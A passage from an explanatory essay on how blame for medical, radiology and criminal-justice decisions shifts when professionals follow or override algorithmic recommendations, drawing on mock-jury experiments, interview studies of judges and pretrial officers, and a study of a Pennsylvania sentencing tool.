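Each row compares doctors who gave the same dose, which separates the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of following standard care. A doctor's rating rose by 1.22 points if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose that was, and by 0.68 points if she gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

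A doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose went against both the AI and standard care, and her rating was 1.90 points lower than if she had accepted it. A doctor who rejected a recommendation of the nonstandard dose still gave standard care, so her rating was only 0.54 points lower. These participants blamed doctors slightly less for accepting unusual advice from an AI than for rejecting it, although legal scholars had warned that accepting it would increase doctors' liability.

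About a third of the people who finished the survey failed the checks, and the groups that read about a doctor rejecting advice were left smaller than the others. Uneven losses can bias a comparison, but Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included everyone.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and doctors from four German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. The table compares all four samples, using differences calculated from the average ratings.

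| Who judged | Participants | Gain from the AI's support | Gain from giving the standard dose | Loss from rejecting standard advice | Loss from rejecting nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1,356 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| American adults, 2023 | 1,202 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 248 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| German adults, 2023 | 1,358 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.51 | −0.14 |

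All four groups blamed doctors more for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. In the three newer samples, whether a doctor accepted or rejected nonstandard advice made no clear difference to blame. A doctor therefore has reason to fear blame for overriding an AI that recommends the usual treatment, but little reason when the AI recommends something unusual. A compulsory police risk score may be closer to the first case, because following the score is itself the usual practice.

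Tobia and colleagues predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. Instead, the gain from the AI's support among American adults was about two-thirds smaller in 2023 than in 2020. Opinion may not have changed this much, because Tacconelli and colleagues also worded the question differently and told participants to imagine a lawsuit.

The patient was always harmed in these experiments, so they measure only how people assign blame after a bad outcome. A doctor must also consider how likely a bad outcome is. Suppose she expects the AI's treatment to harm 10% of patients and her own to harm 5%. If juries would hold her liable for 30% of the harms when she follows the AI and 50% when she overrides it, her risk of liability is 3% if she follows and 2.5% if she overrides. A doctor who is confident enough that the AI is wrong therefore lowers her risk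 of liability by overriding it, even though she would be blamed more for each mistake.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI flagged

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a more common kind of disagreement. According to a summary by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the image and whether it had found the problem.

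Among participants, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For the lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. According to the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists gained little protection when the AI agreed with them. If so, the gap comes mostly from extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. In Kentucky, by contrast, protection from blame may have encouraged judges to release more people.

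Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Among those told that half of its flags were false alarms, only 48.8% held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports a similar effect when the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed. The share of participants who held the radiologist liable fell from half to a third when they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

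These results suggest that participants did more than punish the radiologist for disobeying the AI. They may have taken its flag as evidence that a competent radiologist could have seen the bleed. A flag is weaker evidence of this if half of all flags are false. The radiologist faces more blame for overriding the AI under both explanations, but if jurors treat the flag as evidence, her lawyers can reduce the blame by explaining the AI's error rate.

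In the invented bail example, a penalty that made a wrongful release about 42% worse for the judge was enough to make her jail a man she would otherwise have released. The AI's flag made participants 46% more likely to hold the radiologist liable for the missed bleed and 24% more likely for the missed cancer. If the radiologist cared only about liability, increases of this size could change some of her decisions. If liability made up only a fifth of her concern about missing a bleed, and concern for the patient made up the rest, the 46% increase would make the mistake only about 9% worse for her.

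The order in which the radiologist works also seems to affect blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later mock trial in which nearly 300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI flagged. Depending on the version, he either looked at the scan once, after the flag, or read it on his own and again after seeing the AI's result. Jurors sided with the patient less often when he had read it twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

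The veterinary radiologists who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less. So if a hospital asked its radiologists to work this way, they might override the AI more often and at less risk to themselves.

Doctors worry about being blamed whether they follow an AI or override it. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient then died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Other doctors in the study worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI. The mock trials support both concerns. Participants assigned more blame for overriding a correct AI, but half still held a radiologist liable when the AI had missed the bleed too.

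### When an algorithm becomes the usual choice

Legal commentators expect that doctors may one day be held liable for ignoring an AI if using it becomes part of standard care, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). A psychological experiment suggests that ordinary people's judgments could shift in the same way.

In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025), Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler asked 1,199 Americans to judge mistakes by a person or an algorithm. Of these, 594 read about a college that tested how well an admissions officer or an algorithm could identify applicants who would fail to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of 30. The other 605 read about a company where a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

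The researchers also varied which of the two was the conventional choice. They said this choice had done the job for ten years, was used by 85% of the industry, and was essential to the organisation. Each participant read about errors by either the conventional choice or the alternative, but not both.

When humans were the conventional choice, participants judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human errors, by 0.78 points on a six-point scale in the admissions scenario and 0.69 in the loudspeaker scenario. When algorithms were the conventional choice, the gap shrank to 0.31 and 0.23. Participants also chose whether the organisation should use a human or an algorithm in future, and with algorithms as the convention, the preference for humans disappeared in one scenario and reversed in the other.

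| Scenario | Conventional choice | Still recommended the human after human errors | Still recommended the algorithm after its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

In the admissions scenario, the gap in harshness narrowed mainly because participants judged the human officer more harshly. When algorithms were conventional, harshness ratings for the officer's errors rose from 4.23 to 4.60, while those for the algorithm's errors fell only from 5.01 to 4.91. People can therefore become less forgiving of the person who might replace an algorithm while judging the algorithm's mistakes almost as harshly as before.

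This could turn aversion into compliance as a tool becomes routine. When a police force first introduces a risk score, an officer who follows it and turns out to be wrong has trusted something new and untested, while an officer who relies on her own judgment has done what police have always done. Ten years later, following the score is standard practice, and the officer who overrides it has to explain why. The deviation penalty could grow over that time, so she might go from rejecting the score to following it even if her opinion of it stayed the same.

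Tariq and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a mistake that results from the conventional choice because it feels like a failure to act, which people generally judge less harshly than a harmful action. Participants might also have assumed that a method used by 85% of the industry works fairly well. If so, their preference would be reasonable, and a professional who followed the method for the same reason would not be showing compliance bias.

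The experiment doesn't show that any of this happens at work. Participants read a short invented story in which nobody overrode an algorithm, and they judged the person or algorithm that made the decision, not a professional who had received advice. Even when the algorithm was conventional, about 80% of those who saw it fail in the admissions scenario recommended a human instead, although it had missed more than half of the students it was supposed to identify.

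Routine use doesn't necessarily increase compliance. Releases rose after Kentucky introduced its recommendations, but the increase had disappeared within a couple of years. A tool that people stop paying attention to may remain in use without becoming the accepted way to decide.

### Judges who cite the score when it helps

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those handling pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts. He also watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

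Several judges were afraid of releasing someone who would then appear in the news for hurting another person, but faced no comparable public reaction when they detained someone who would have been harmless. A score gave them something to cite, and one judge said he sometimes used it to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. This fits the theory that a recommendation to release protects judges from blame.

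But judges also departed from scores when they wanted to. In one hearing, a public defender argued for releasing a man because his score was low. The judge interrupted to order detention, pointing out that the man had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine. Many judges began hearings by saying that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions, then said they were making some of those decisions "despite" the score. Esthappan found that judges suffered no political harm for being harsher than a score suggested.

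If a judge decides first and then looks for support, her decision will match the score in the court's records even though the score didn't influence it. Other judges seemed to rely on the score, mainly when they were short of time. One said that when he came to court unprepared, he went straight to the score because he couldn't read the whole file.

### Staff who fear blame for following

Before a judge hears a case in Virginia, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and sends the court a recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in such work, 48 of them in Virginia. The officers can override the tool's recommendation if they explain why, although under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases.

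Some officers overrode recommendations to release because they feared blame for following them. One said she would recommend against bail for a man charged with rape, even if the tool favoured it, because "I don't want it to come back on me". She preferred to override the tool and let the judge override her. At another agency, prosecutors had blamed some officers personally for the tool's recommendations, so the agency began adding a note to each report saying the recommendation was automatic and didn't reflect the staff's opinion.

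The state's endorsement of the tool didn't make these officers feel safe. They expected people to blame them for the release itself, so in terms of the bail model, they thought a wrongful release would hurt them about as much with the tool's support as without it. A mock trial about a doctor may not capture this, because either treatment can visibly harm a patient, while a pretrial officer who recommends detention will rarely be proved wrong.

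Officers also overrode the tool for reasons other than fear of blame. Some thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail because they might overdose if released. The tool predicted only whether defendants would miss court or commit another crime. These officers disagreed with its definition of danger, so evidence that it predicted crime accurately would not have changed their minds.

The officers could also influence the outcome without recording an override. Some described aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report to avoid exceeding the 15% limit. One officer said that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, she sometimes changed the answers about employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. She might keep a new answer if she thought it was legitimate.

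So at least one professional adjusts the answers until the software agrees with her, though nobody has established that the Spanish police do the same. An agency that limits overrides can also record at least 85% acceptance simply because its staff obey the limit. But Riley did not count these workarounds, and the officer who changed answers said that doing so usually made no difference.

### A tool that judges ignored

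Pennsylvania spent nearly a decade developing a risk tool to help judges identify people who might receive an alternative to prison. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool.

After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts, including a risk score that judges could see. The remaining tool encouraged judges to order a report with more information about people at low or high risk. Many judges said they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant, or that their county's reports already included another risk assessment. A report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for weeks because of a computer program. Some judges didn't know the tool existed or where to find its output.

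Pruss argues that judges behaved this way mainly because of how the commission had designed and introduced the tool, not because they distrusted algorithms. The tool gave them little they could use, and even judges who supported risk assessment in general did not find it useful. Most judges wanted more data. Many worried about racial bias, but these worries were secondary.

The Pennsylvania judges were legally instructed to consult the tool but apparently expected no trouble if they ignored it. An institution's endorsement of a tool may therefore affect behaviour only if someone notices and reacts when a professional departs from the recommendation. The judges' behaviour is weak evidence about whether they would use a tool that helped them, though a psychologist might mistake it for algorithm aversion.

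### What professionals say and what they do

In its own early analysis, the commission also found that the Pennsylvania tool had no effect, so the judges' accounts matched their behaviour. Professionals' accounts aren't always so reliable, as with the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared.

Admissions of self-protection, such as a judge saying he uses a score to justify an unpopular decision, are fairly credible because they don't flatter the speaker. But a few dozen interviews can't establish how often professionals act for this reason, and those who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who refuse. Changes in behaviour, such as the extra detentions just before an election, provide a partial check on the interviews.

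People who say they generally follow a tool can also override it often. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a risk tool's recommendations. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could truthfully have said the same, because their decisions matched 82% of recommendations, yet they overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

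*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) combined interviews with an experiment in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Most would have earned more by always choosing the applicant whom the AI rated higher. But even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time.

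In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants were generally positive about using AI at work. They said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI. These statements can be consistent with how little participants followed the AI in the experiment, because no employer had told them to follow it. If their own employer told them to, they might follow the AI much more without trusting it any more. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test this.

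### Expected blame and actual discipline

The mock jurors' verdicts had no consequences for anyone. The participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case together. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury decides them, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Likely verdicts might also affect a doctor through her hospital's policies or her insurer's advice.

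Actual discipline for overriding an algorithm may be mild. One of the Virginian officers overrode the tool so often that the state asked him about it. He said his superiors occasionally checked his compliance rate but had never punished him. Following an algorithm doesn't guarantee protection from blame, as the verdict against the Spanish state after a killing in a VioGén case showed.

A deviation penalty depends on what the professional expects, so it can affect her decisions even if no one has ever lost a job over an override. An officer who wrongly believes that her superiors punish overrides will comply just as readily as one who is right. Her agency could correct that belief by telling staff how it has treated people whose overrides turned out badly. If it has treated those people more harshly than colleagues who made the same mistakes by following the software, this information would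 make staff more cautious about overriding.
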